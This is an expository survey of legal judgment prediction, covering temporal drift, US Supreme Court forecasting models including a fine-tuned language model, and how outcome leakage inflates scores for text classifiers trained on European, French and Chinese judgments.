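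Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling measured how time affects prediction at the Strasbourg court. They trained models on words and phrases from the procedure and facts sections of judgments on three rights: freedom from torture and inhuman treatment, the right to a fair trial, and respect for private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of the cases in each set, so the majority baseline is 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

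| Training and test cases | Torture | Fair trial | Private life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years mixed | 78 | 78 | 72 | 76 |
| Trained up to 2013, tested on 2014–15 | 72 | 64 | 69 | 68 |
| Trained up to 2013, tested on 2016–17 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Trained up to 2005, tested on 2016–17 | 69 | 59 | 46 | 58 |

The first three rows use the same amount of training data, so a smaller training set does not explain the fall from 76% to 68% or 66%. (With all the available cases, the mixed-year score was 77%.) The difference between 68% and 66% is too small to mean much with test sets of 204 and 286 cases. The last row is harder to interpret because stopping at 2005 left less than half as many training cases, and the private life score of 46% comes from only 56 test cases, too few to distinguish it from guessing. Still, it is plausible that the right to private life has changed most. It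 covers correspondence, for example, which now takes forms that hardly existed a few decades ago.

### Three periods in Ukraine

A much larger experiment used a more abrupt change. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–13), the years after Russia's annexation of Crimea (2014–21), and the full-scale invasion (2022–26). The models read the facts section and predicted whether the court had granted the claim, dismissed it or granted it in part. Ovcharov trained each model on one period and tested it on all three. These are the macro-F1 scores, in percent, for the smaller of two general-purpose language models:

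| Trained on | Tested on 2008–13 | Tested on 2014–21 | Tested on 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–13 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–21 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–26 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on pre-war decisions lost 20.3 points when tested on decisions from the invasion period, and the larger general model lost 27.2. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), Ovcharov had already found a loss of 27.9 points with a simpler method based on word frequencies. The model trained on invasion-period decisions, by contrast, scored nine points higher on pre-war cases than on cases from its own period.

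These gains and losses partly reflect how hard the test cases were. Even a model trained on invasion-period decisions scored only 60.3 on that period, so the later cases were harder for all the models. Comparing models on the same test cases is more informative. On invasion-period cases, the model trained on pre-war decisions scored 13.4 points lower than the one trained on invasion-period decisions, which is a better estimate of how much old training data lowers scores. On pre-war cases, the model trained on invasion-period decisions scored slightly higher.

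Two models pretrained on legal texts had forward losses of only 11.2 and 12.2 points, but this is weak evidence that legal training protects against drift. Both models started from lower scores, and the same comparison shows that on the invasion period they were still 18.4 and 14.2 points behind versions trained on recent decisions.

Ovcharov explains the asymmetry by arguing that legal language is additive. Courts keep applying old statutes alongside new ones, so recent decisions contain both, while pre-war decisions contain nothing about martial law. The scores for individual outcomes offer some support for this. Martial law had introduced new grounds for dismissal, and the smaller general model's F1 fell by 21.8 points for dismissed claims, compared with 10.4 for partly granted ones. Ovcharov also points to new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but these can hardly explain much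 of the fall because the dataset consists of civil and commercial cases.

Starting a model's training with Swiss judgments raised its scores in all three periods but left the forward loss almost unchanged, at 21.3 points. Further training in chronological order was more effective. Ovcharov continued training the general models trained on pre-war decisions, using the second period and then the third. Their scores rose by 16.5 and 19.0 points on the invasion period, to about 60, and improved slightly on pre-war cases. When the order was reversed, the models lost 12 to 14 points on the invasion period as they were trained on the older decisions. Each result comes from only one or two training runs, but the differences are large.

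Retraining brought the models roughly level with those trained only on recent decisions, but it required 120,000 decisions from the new period, most of which had not yet been made in the spring of 2022. The same delay follows any major ruling. After *Griggs*, a lawyer could read the Supreme Court's opinion and advise a client the next day, but a model that learns only from outcomes could not have picked up the change until other workers had sued and won.

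## Predicting the US Supreme Court from case features and past votes

The Supreme Court is difficult to predict because it can replace an established rule in a single decision, as it did in *Griggs*. It is otherwise well suited to prediction, because the same nine justices hear nearly every case, their votes are public, and in almost every case they decide whether the lower court's decision should stand. Data on past decisions are also easy to obtain. The Supreme Court Database, which the political scientist Harold Spaeth and others built over many years, covers more than two centuries of decisions and records up to 240 variables for each case.

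### From a case file to a predicted vote

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal specialists for every case argued in the 2002 term. The model and the specialists both made their predictions before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), a shorter report by the same team, explains how the model worked.

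The first step was to code each case, which means reducing it to a few standard features. The team used six:

- the circuit (the regional federal appeal court) that the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, the party asking the court to overturn the decision
- the type of respondent, the party defending it
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

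The researchers took the area of law and the ideological direction of the lower court's decision from the petitioner's brief, so they had all six features before oral argument.

The second step was to build a classification tree for each justice. A classification tree is a series of questions about the features, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Software chooses the questions that best separate past votes to reverse from past votes to affirm. The first question in the tree for Justice O'Connor, then the pivotal member of the court, was whether the lower court's decision was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted a vote to reverse. If it was conservative, more questions followed, including one about the circuit, because O'Connor tended to uphold conservative decisions from the Second Circuit.

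In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, an appeals court had allowed a law school to consider race in admissions. The team coded this as a liberal decision on civil rights, so the tree wrongly predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse. *Gratz v. Bollinger*, on undergraduate admissions at the same university, had identical features, so the tree made the same prediction, this time correctly. No model limited to those six features could have predicted both votes correctly.

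The third step was to forecast the outcome, starting with two further trees. One predicted whether the decision would be unanimous and liberal, the other whether it would be unanimous and conservative. If exactly one of these predictions was positive, it became the forecast. Otherwise, each justice's tree predicted a vote, in some cases using the predicted votes of colleagues, and the majority of the nine predicted votes determined the forecast.

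### Combining nine probabilities

Counting predicted votes ignores how likely each one is. If a model gives every justice a 60% chance of voting to reverse, a simple count predicts a 9–0 reversal, which sounds certain. The chance of at least five votes to reverse would be 73% if the justices voted independently and 60% if they always voted together. The chance of reversal therefore depends on how closely the votes are linked as well as on the nine probabilities.

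Stiglitz uses simulation to turn the justices' probabilities into a forecast for the case. In each of 10,000 trials per case, a computer draws nine votes at random according to those probabilities, and the forecast is the share of trials with a majority to reverse. Stiglitz links the votes with a one-factor Gaussian copula. For each justice *i*, the computer calculates √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ, where M is a random number shared by the whole court in that trial, Eᵢ is a random number for that justice alone, and both come from a standard bell curve. The justice votes to reverse if the result falls below a threshold, which is set to match that justice's probability of reversing. The votes are independent when ρ is 0 and depend entirely on M when ρ is 1. With ρ at 0.5, the chance of reversal in the example is about 63%. Stiglitz chose ρ using validation data, which are cases used to make such choices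 rather than to test the finished model.

Because a majority of the votes decides a case, a forecaster can predict individual votes well and outcomes poorly, or the reverse. A model can get four votes wrong in a 9–0 case and still predict the winner, while one wrong vote in a 5–4 case can be enough to get the outcome wrong.

### The contest of 2002

The team trained its classification trees on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It compared the trees' predictions with those of 83 experts (71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers), 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert predicted only cases in their own field and could consult any source.

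The model predicted 51 of 68 case outcomes correctly, or 75%, while the specialists' 171 individual predictions were right 59% of the time. The two were almost equally accurate on justices' votes, at 67% for the model and 68% for the specialists. The specialists were best at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst at predicting O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. The model predicted the votes of O'Connor, Kennedy and Rehnquist considerably better than the specialists did, which explains much of its lead on outcomes.

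Letting the specialists on each case vote narrows their gap with the model, though their pooled score of 66% leaves out seven cases in which two specialists disagreed and there was no third. If the specialists would have done about as well on those seven as on the rest, a difference this large could easily be chance. With only 68 cases, the 95% range around the model's own score of 75% runs from about 65% to 85%, and always predicting reversal is right about two-thirds of the time in modern terms. The model clearly beat individual specialists, but one term was too short to show that it could do much better than always predicting reversal. Because of a software bug, the forecasts first posted on the project's website were also not the ones the trees had produced, and the team later replaced them.

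The specialists did better than the model in one area, judicial power, which covers technical questions of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the court had to decide whether a statute's wording prevented a defendant from moving a case from state to federal court. All three specialists correctly predicted that the court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The answer probably depended on the statute's text, which none of the six features captured. There were only eight judicial power cases, but the result suggests that coarse features are least useful where the legal question is narrow.

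### A model for any term

The 2002 trees worked only while the same nine justices sat together. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* describes a model that still works when a justice leaves. The model uses the justice's identity as one feature among many, along with summaries of past behaviour, such as how often the justice has voted to reverse, how often they dissent, and how far their usual ideological direction is from that of the decision under review. Once the data are converted into yes-or-no columns and numbers, each vote has about 1,500 features.

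The model is a random forest, a large set of classification trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Averaging their predictions reduces the effect of chance patterns in any one tree. For every term from 1816 to 2014, the researchers trained the forest only on earlier terms and predicted that term's decisions. They added five trees a year and started a new forest when a justice joined or left the court.

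The random forest correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes across some 28,000 cases. The paper reports 71.9% accuracy for votes, although its recall figures imply about 70%. The court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history, so "always reverse" is a poor baseline over two centuries. The researchers used a stronger one, which predicts whichever result was more common in the previous ten years. They chose ten years because it worked nearly best in hindsight. This rule got 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes right. The forest's lead of about three points on cases is too large to be luck with so many decisions, but it is small for a model with 1,500 features. The forest's performance relative to both this rule and "always reverse" worsened under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005.

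The random forest also uses some information that would have come too late for many users. One feature is the time between oral argument and the decision, which tends to be short when the justices agree. A forecast can be updated while a case is pending, as the researchers point out, but a lawyer on the day of the argument doesn't yet know how long the decision will take.

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, added 55 variables drawn from oral argument transcripts. They used boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence and gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. On cases from 2005 to 2015, their model was right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for always predicting a win for the petitioner. That is about five more correct predictions in a term of 80 cases, so the paper's figure of seven seems too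 high. They split the cases into training and test sets at random, which may have raised the score.

Their most useful finding is that the justices' questions apparently helped the model much more than the facts about where a case came from and who the parties were. With only the coded case features, the model was right 61% of the time, seven points below the baseline. With only the oral argument variables, it was right 72.5% of the time.

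Reversal rates by circuit can be unstable. According to SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025), the court reversed every decision it reviewed from the First, Fourth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits that term. But only four of the cases came from the Ninth Circuit, usually the most reviewed, while 13 came from the Fifth. It would take many years of cases to tell whether such a pattern reflects more than chance, and the judges on a circuit change in the meantime.

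### A language model trained on votes

Coding cases by hand also takes a lot of time. Josh Blackman, who helped develop the random forest, gave up on it partly for this reason, as he explains in *do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mainly by law professors. Stiglitz automated the work by using LLMs to extract features from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. Some features are familiar, such as the area of law, but others describe what would follow from adopting one legal rule instead of another, how often each justice questioned each side, whether the questions were friendly or hostile, and who interrupted whom.

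A second language model makes the prediction. Stiglitz took Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each justice in each case, the model receives the extracted features and returns the probability of a vote to reverse. It runs several times with parts randomly switched off, and the average result goes into the simulation described above. The fine-tuning took only three or four hours on one processor. Data quality seems to have mattered more than the settings, since correcting a formatting error in the training data raised accuracy by two to four points.

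Stiglitz tested the model on 501 votes in 56 cases from the 2024 term and reran the two older models on the same term. The human predictions used for comparison come from FantasySCOTUS, an online game Blackman started in 2009 in which players predict each justice's vote.

| Predictor, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Random forest, all features | 68% | 75% |
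| Random forest, only features known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Classification trees of 2004, simplified | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

The older models predicted case outcomes no better than always guessing reversal, except that the forest got one more case right with the help of late information. The new model was clearly better than all of them at predicting votes. The crowd beat the new model on votes by seven points, though the crowd had more information and time.

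The model's Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Predicting every case from the base rate alone would have scored about 0.20, so the model's probabilities added some information, but not much. Every case prediction made with at least 75% confidence was correct.

Its main weakness was in recognising affirmances. It predicted only nine, of which seven were correct, and the court actually affirmed in 15 cases. Stiglitz suggests that when a case offers only a weak signal, the model falls back on the more common result. It missed five of the six unanimous affirmances that Stiglitz lists, including the case that upheld the law against TikTok. (These numbers don't quite agree with Stiglitz's table of results by vote margin, which implies only three errors in all the unanimous cases.)

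### Results by justice and by area of law

Stiglitz reports that the votes of Sotomayor and Jackson, the two most liberal justices, were the easiest to predict, and that Alito's were the hardest. Alito and Thomas are the most conservative justices, so this seems to count against the common view that the most ideological justices are the most predictable. But the justices vote to reverse at different rates, which accuracy alone does not show. The precision and recall that Stiglitz gives for each justice can be used to estimate how often always predicting a vote to reverse would have been right.

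| Justice | Model correct | Always "reverse" correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Jackson | 86% | 71% | 15 |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Alito | 67% | 56% | 11 |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | 11 |
| Kagan | 71% | 65% | 6 |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Roberts | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | 0 |

By this measure, the model added most for justices towards either end of the court and almost nothing for Roberts and Kavanaugh, who often decide close cases. The specialists showed much the same pattern in 2002. Each row is based on at most 57 votes, so differences of a few points mean little.

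The results by area of law should also be compared with always predicting reversal. The model was least accurate in criminal procedure, where it got six of ten cases right, the same number as always predicting reversal would have. Stiglitz suggests that judges may have more discretion in that area. In economic cases the model predicted reversal all 16 times and was right in 12. On judicial power it got 11 of 12 cases right, while always predicting reversal would have got nine. It was also right in all eight civil rights cases. Judicial power was the area where the 2002 model did worst against the specialists, but unlike Stiglitz's model, it did not have the briefs and the argument.

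### What oral argument adds

To measure how much the oral argument helped, Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without it. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on cases. The second version still beat "always reverse" on votes, but it got 40 cases right, one fewer than "always reverse" did. Kaufman and colleagues had found the same thing with a much simpler model. Clients decide whether to appeal long before the argument, so they would have to rely on something like the second version.

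Including the argument raised the model's accuracy by at least ten percentage points for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but by almost nothing for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Without it, the model predicted Gorsuch's votes correctly only around 55% of the time, no better than always guessing "reverse".

Skilled human forecasters also listen to the justices' questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) includes an account by that season's winner, a political science student from St Petersburg with no legal training. Muzyka pays most attention to friendly questions, because justices challenge both sides but seldom help the side they will vote against. He finds Alito, Sotomayor and Jackson the easiest to read. The model's results are consistent with his view of Sotomayor and Jackson but not of Alito, so either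 Muzyka notices something in Alito's questions that the extracted features don't capture, or the model could already predict Alito's votes equally well from other information.

Muzyka also finds technical cases about statutes harder than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often come to them without firm views. The model's results by date are consistent with this: it got 90% of the June cases right, when the court usually decides its most controversial cases, and 67% of those from March to May. Stiglitz attributes the difference to controversial cases tending to divide the justices along familiar lines. This can be only part of the reason. The Washington Times (2025), using figures from Adam Feldman, who compiles statistics on the court, reported that the six Republican appointees outvoted the other three in just 9% of that term's cases, or about five. It would also help to know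 how often the court reversed in June, since a high rate would make those cases easier for any model that leans towards reversal.

### How far to trust the 82%

The test covered one term and fewer than 60 cases. The 95% range for the model's accuracy on cases runs from about 72% to 92%, which includes both the crowd's 76% and the 73% from always predicting reversal. The model departed from always predicting reversal in nine cases, where it predicted an affirmance, and it was right in seven of them. A fair coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so this result is also inconclusive. The nine-point lead on votes is better evidence that the model has some skill, though votes in the same case are not independent.

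The model's lead over the crowd is even weaker. In the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by vote margin, the model correctly predicted two more than the crowd, one decided 8–1 and one decided 7–2. The crowd also had a poor term. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, it had predicted 83% of cases correctly the year before.

Another possible problem is that the features contained information about the results. The predicting model, Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so its original training cannot have included the results. But Stiglitz used other, unnamed "frontier LLMs" to extract the features, and newer models may have been trained on news reports or opinions from the test term. If they were, their descriptions of the stakes of a case or the tone of a question could have hinted at the result. Stiglitz states in the appendix that the predicting model had no exposure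 to the 2024 term, but does not discuss whether the extracting models did.

The version without oral argument did no better than the blind guess on cases, which suggests that the descriptions of the briefs and the lower court's decision did not contain strong hints of the outcome. It is harder to rule out hints in the descriptions of the argument, because they depend on judging whether a question was friendly, and knowledge of the vote could easily influence that judgment. One check would be to extract the features again with a model released before the term and see whether the accuracy holds. Stiglitz's live forecasts for the 2025 term avoid the problem.

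### The 2025 term

*How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) applies simpler methods to 495 votes in 56 signed decisions from that term. It compares several measures of oral argument, such as the number of words and questions directed at each side, with scores for the justices' ideology, combinations of the two, and a rule that always picks the petitioner. Feldman separates votes from winners because a method can predict most votes correctly and still miss the justices who decide the case, a problem that also mattered in 2002. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested prompted language models on the same term and also warn that conventional measures made the models look better than they were.

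Feldman gives an example of an oral argument that misled observers. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the police had obtained a suspect's phone location records under a geofence warrant, which covers every phone in an area at a certain time. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants and had not accepted Chatrie's constitutional challenge. The court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, and left the validity of the warrant to the lower courts.

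A second analysis of the term, Legalytics' *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, compared 57 oral arguments with the opinions that followed and scored how closely the reasoning matched. The average was 88.6 out of 100. The scoring used the completed opinions, so the average measures shared content and is not a success rate for forecasts. *Chatrie* scored 87.8, close to the average, because the opinion addressed the privacy questions that the justices had discussed.

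## Predicting outcomes from the text of judgments

Few courts have anything like the Supreme Court Database, but many publish their judgments online. A text classifier, which sorts documents into categories by their wording, can learn from those judgments without anyone coding the cases first. Most of the papers in Medvedeva and McBride's survey use this method. But a court writes its judgment after reaching a decision, so the wording may reveal the result the classifier is supposed to predict.

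### From word counts to a prediction

The simplest text classifiers count word sequences, known as n-grams. Training gives each sequence a weight, which is positive if the sequence points towards one outcome and negative if it points towards the other. To classify a new case, the model multiplies each weight by the number of times the sequence appears, adds up the results and predicts the first outcome if the total is above zero.

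Suppose a model for police ill-treatment cases starts from −0.3 and has learned weights of +1.2 for "bruises", +0.5 for "police station" and −0.9 for "no complaint". A text that contains each of these once scores 0.5, which is above zero, so the model predicts a violation. Real models have thousands of weights. Many also use TF-IDF, a formula that gives less importance to word sequences found in nearly every document. A support vector machine (SVM) is a popular linear classifier whose weights leave the widest possible gap between the two groups of training cases.

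Anyone can inspect the weights of a model based on word counts, but such a model captures little about word order. "The officers struck the applicant" and "the applicant struck the officers" contain the same words, so their word counts are identical. Counting sequences of two or three words helps only a little.

A neural encoder handles context better than a model that gives each word a fixed weight. It turns each word into a list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the surrounding words, so "struck" can have different numbers in different sentences. An attention layer then combines the lists into one for the whole document, giving some words more influence than others, and a final layer converts that list into a probability. However, the encoder's predictions can't be explained by looking at a table of word weights.

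### The Strasbourg experiments of 2016 and 2019

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) studied 584 cases: 250 on torture and inhuman treatment, 80 on fair trials and 254 on private life. The court had found a violation in half the cases for each right, so a blind guess would be right 50% of the time. They took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of up to four words and grouped those that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 topics. They then trained a linear support vector machine for each right and tested it by cross-validation, holding back a tenth of the cases each time.

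The best combination used the topics and the section of the judgment called "the circumstances of the case". Its predictions were correct 79% of the time on average, with 75% for torture, 84% for fair trials and 78% for private life. The fair trial figure is based on only 80 cases, so its 95% range runs from about 76% to 92%. The algorithm added up the weights of word sequences and topics, but the Daily Telegraph reported that it could weigh up "moral considerations" (quoted in Prakken (2024), *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*).

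The circumstances section alone gave 76% accuracy, while the section containing the legal arguments gave only 62%. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for the view that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules. But the comparison is weak because 360 of the 584 documents had no legal section. According to the paper, the court had declared those cases inadmissible, which counted as "no violation". However, only 292 cases had that label, so at least 68 of the documents without a legal section must have been violation cases. The software may have failed to find the section in some judgments.

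The 79% may also be too high. Medvedeva and colleagues report that the inputs still included some of the court's arguments, including references to the outcome. One of the most predictive topics for private-life cases contained fragments such as "prevention disorder crime" and "interest national security". These come from the Convention's list of permitted reasons for interfering with private life, which the court normally quotes when it discusses whether an interference was justified.

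Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, used neural encoders to predict from the facts section of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found any violation. Their dataset contained about 11,500 cases. They trained the models on cases up to 2013 and tested them on 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018. The court had found a violation in 66% of the test cases.

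| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "violation" | 39.7 |
| Coin toss | 49.1 |
| Linear SVM on word sequences | 71.8 |
| Neural encoder reading the facts as one text | 79.5 |
| Neural encoder reading fact by fact | 80.5 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 82.0 |

BERT is a language model that developers train on a large body of general text before adapting it to a task. It can process only 512 word pieces at a time, but the facts in these cases averaged about 2,600 words. The hierarchical version avoids this limit by encoding each numbered fact separately and then combining the results. Ordinary BERT, which received only the beginning of each text, scored 17, far worse than a coin toss. Chalkidis and colleagues attribute this to the missing text, but that can hardly be the whole reason, since Medvedeva and colleagues later scored 90 on one year's judgments with a legal version of BERT that had the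 same limit.

More detailed predictions were much harder. The best F1 fell to 60.0 when the models had to predict which articles of the Convention the state had violated. The models also tried to predict the importance rating that the court gives each case, from 1 (a key case) to 4. Their average error was larger than that from giving every case the most common rating, although the best model ranked the cases moderately well.

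The attention scores give some idea of what the fact-by-fact model used. In one case about police violence, the model gave high scores to the paragraphs describing the beating and to words such as "concussion" and "bruises". It also gave high scores to "Kharkiv" and the name of the local police station, which may have been clues to which state was being sued. Chalkidis and colleagues warn that such scores are far from being justifications a lawyer could trust.

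### Facts written after the decision

A judgment describes a dispute after the judge has chosen between the parties' accounts. Before the hearing, an injured warehouse worker says that the forklift's brakes failed, and the manufacturer says that the worker ignored a warning light. The judgment might state that the brakes failed and no warning light came on, and it probably leaves out whatever turned out not to matter. A model that predicts the outcome from the judge's version is therefore using text that already answers the main question in the dispute.

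This leakage affects both Strasbourg experiments. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might describe the facts to suit its conclusion, but they gave reasons to expect only a limited effect. The Strasbourg court has few powers to investigate and mostly takes its facts from national courts. By that stage the parties usually agree on what happened and disagree about whether it broke the Convention. The court also has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to omit a crucial event. These arguments are weaker for a trial court or tribunal, where the main dispute is often about the facts.

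A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the outcome in the data but has no bearing on the legal question. A stray "the claim succeeds" in a summary of the facts is both a shortcut and leakage. A city's name can be a shortcut without being leakage, because the parties know it from the start. A finding that officers beat a prisoner is relevant to the legal question, so it isn't a shortcut, but it is leakage if the government had denied the beating. Researchers can delete stray phrases, but deleting the findings of fact would remove most of the case.

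Systems that explain their predictions have the same problem. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, points to models that highlight the sentences behind a prediction. When those sentences come from a finished judgment, the system is explaining a decision a court has already made.

### French set phrases

The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, checks whether the lower court applied the law properly, without retrying the facts. It either rejects the appeal or quashes the decision. *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases* (Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues, 2017) trained a linear SVM on about 126,000 of its rulings. With six possible outcomes, the model was 96.9% accurate, while always predicting rejection would have been right about 54% of the time. *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the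 Legal Domain* (Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues, 2017) raised accuracy to 98.6% by averaging the probabilities from several classifiers.

Because the rulings stated their own results, the researchers deleted the outcome words, first nouns ("cassation") and then verbs ("casse"), and checked the 20 most predictive words for any others. They hoped the remaining text would resemble the draft description that a lawyer has before going to court. But the most predictive two- and three-word sequences were fragments such as "la cause", "le pourvoi" (the appeal) and "et pour être" rather than facts. The researchers concluded that these were stock expressions typical of a particular kind of ruling.

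Two of these fragments, "la cause et les parties" (the case and the parties) and "pour être fait droit" (for judgment to be given), match the court's traditional order after quashing a decision. The order returns the case and the parties to their earlier position and sends them to another court for judgment. If that order was still in the text, the classifier was close to doing outcome identification. Zambrano (2025) notes in *The Judge Variable* that the court also typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it quashes the decision. Zambrano did not measure how much the classifiers relied on this difference, but it would help to explain such high scores.

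*A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a French ruling can be decoded from set wording alone. It applies fixed search patterns to the court's reasons in 86,464 civil rulings from 2016 to 2025. Because one ruling may accept some grounds of appeal and reject others, it treats each of the 121,536 grounds separately. When a ground succeeds, the reasons usually open with the legal provisions the court relies on ("Vu l'article…"). When a ground fails, they may include the phrase "le moyen n'est pas fondé" (the ground is unfounded).

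The patterns classified 96% of the grounds as accepted or rejected. They also sorted the grounds by the legal reason for success or failure, and agreed with legally trained annotators on 91% of a sample of 400. Language models adapted to the same task did no better overall. Floro and colleagues can legitimately use the court's reasons because they want to describe how it rules. Using the same patterns in a forecast would be leakage, since the reasons reveal the outcome.

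A court can also change its stock phrases without changing the law. In October 2019, France's Cour de cassation adopted a more direct style. It now gives its reasons under the heading "Réponse de la Cour" instead of opening them with "Attendu que" (whereas). A classifier that depended on the old phrases could lose accuracy on new rulings even if the judges decided cases the same way as before.

### Charges and sentences in China

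Chinese criminal datasets show a kind of leakage that doesn't depend on stock phrases. The best-known dataset, CAIL2018, contains 2.6 million cases published by the Supreme People's Court. The models take a description of the facts and predict the charge, the relevant articles of law and the sentence. These are some of the results Zambrano collected from studies that used parts of CAIL2018.

| Year of study | Cases used | Charge correct | Sentence correct |
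|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 113,000 | 86% | 38% |
| 2019 | 1,588,000 | 98% | 60% |
| 2021 | 1,773,000 | 98% | 65% |
| 2025 | 82,000 | 96% | 55% |

Once a court has found that the defendant secretly took a phone from a shop counter, the charge is fairly obvious. The length of the sentence is less obvious because it can also depend on the defendant's record, any repayment and the judge's discretion. Before the trial, the whole dispute may be whether the defendant took the phone, and a model that receives the court's findings can't help with that.

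The gap between the two columns does not measure leakage. Prison sentences vary in length, but an accuracy score counts a prediction that is slightly too long as just as wrong as one that is ten years too long. Zambrano also notes that a Taiwanese study reporting 81% accuracy on sentences put acquittals in the same category as prison terms of under four months, so a correct prediction might not show whether the defendant was convicted. High accuracy on charges can also hide failures on rare ones. One 2018 model, tested on another Chinese dataset, got 95% of charges right but had an F1 of only 49.

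### Predicting from earlier documents

Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023. They found that 12 (about 7%) used data suitable for forecasting, and only seven of those used text. Three other papers used private data, and Medvedeva and McBride could not establish whether all of it existed before the decisions. Prakken writes that the other 159 papers need the decision they are supposed to predict, which is slightly too strong because the 159 include those three. The survey also predates most of the work with large language models, so the 7% may no longer describe the field.

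Medvedeva and colleagues measured the effect most directly, using the summaries of communicated cases that the Strasbourg court publishes when it asks a government to respond. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes their earlier website, which used these summaries to make forecasts and displayed them beside the court's eventual decisions. For the 2021 study, Medvedeva and colleagues trained the same kinds of model twice on the same cases, once with the communicated summaries and once with the facts sections of the final judgments. The table gives macro-F1, in percent.

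| Test year | SVM, communicated case | SVM, final judgment | Hierarchical BERT, communicated case | Hierarchical BERT, final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 64 | 75 | 66 | 82 |
| 2017 | 65 | 78 | 66 | 84 |
| 2018 | 66 | 78 | 67 | 83 |
| 2019 | 65 | 79 | 64 | 92 |
| 2020 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 56 |

From 2016 to 2019, models scored 11 to 28 points higher on final judgments than on communicated cases. The 28-point gap, which Medvedeva and McBride quote in their survey, comes from the best model in a single year, and a gap of 11 to 18 points is more typical. Neural encoders beat the SVM on final judgments but had no clear advantage on communicated cases. Forecasting scores on communicated cases also stayed about the same, even though the training set grew from 640 to 2,264 cases over the five tests.

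In 2019 the SVM correctly predicted the outcome of 67% of communicated cases, compared with 58% for the majority baseline of always predicting a violation. In 2020 it was right in 65%, two percentage points below the majority baseline.

When the researchers cut the facts sections to the length of the communicated cases, the SVM's scores hardly changed, so length does not explain the gap. They infer that the outcome affects how the court words the facts. The SVM's weights are consistent with this. The 100 most heavily weighted sequences averaged 2.5 words in the model for final judgments and 1.4 in the model for communicated cases, as one would expect if the model for final judgments had found set phrases.

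But a communicated case also leaves out legitimate information, because the government has not yet replied. The final judgment draws on both sides and on the court's own examination, so some of the gap in scores reflects what the court learned in the meantime. A lawyer forecasting early in the case would lack that information too, so the lower score is still the right one for judging a forecasting tool.

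The score of 92 for 2019 looks suspicious for another reason. That model used at most the first eight facts of each case, and Medvedeva and colleagues say that the opening facts generally cover the procedure and the applicant, not the events behind the complaint. The "no violation" group also included applications that the court had declared inadmissible. If the court words those decisions differently from full judgments, the model may partly have learned to distinguish the two kinds of document. In 2020 its score fell to 56. This could happen if a cue disappeared, but the researchers compared the length, vocabulary, format and countries of the 2020 cases with those of earlier years and found no explanation.

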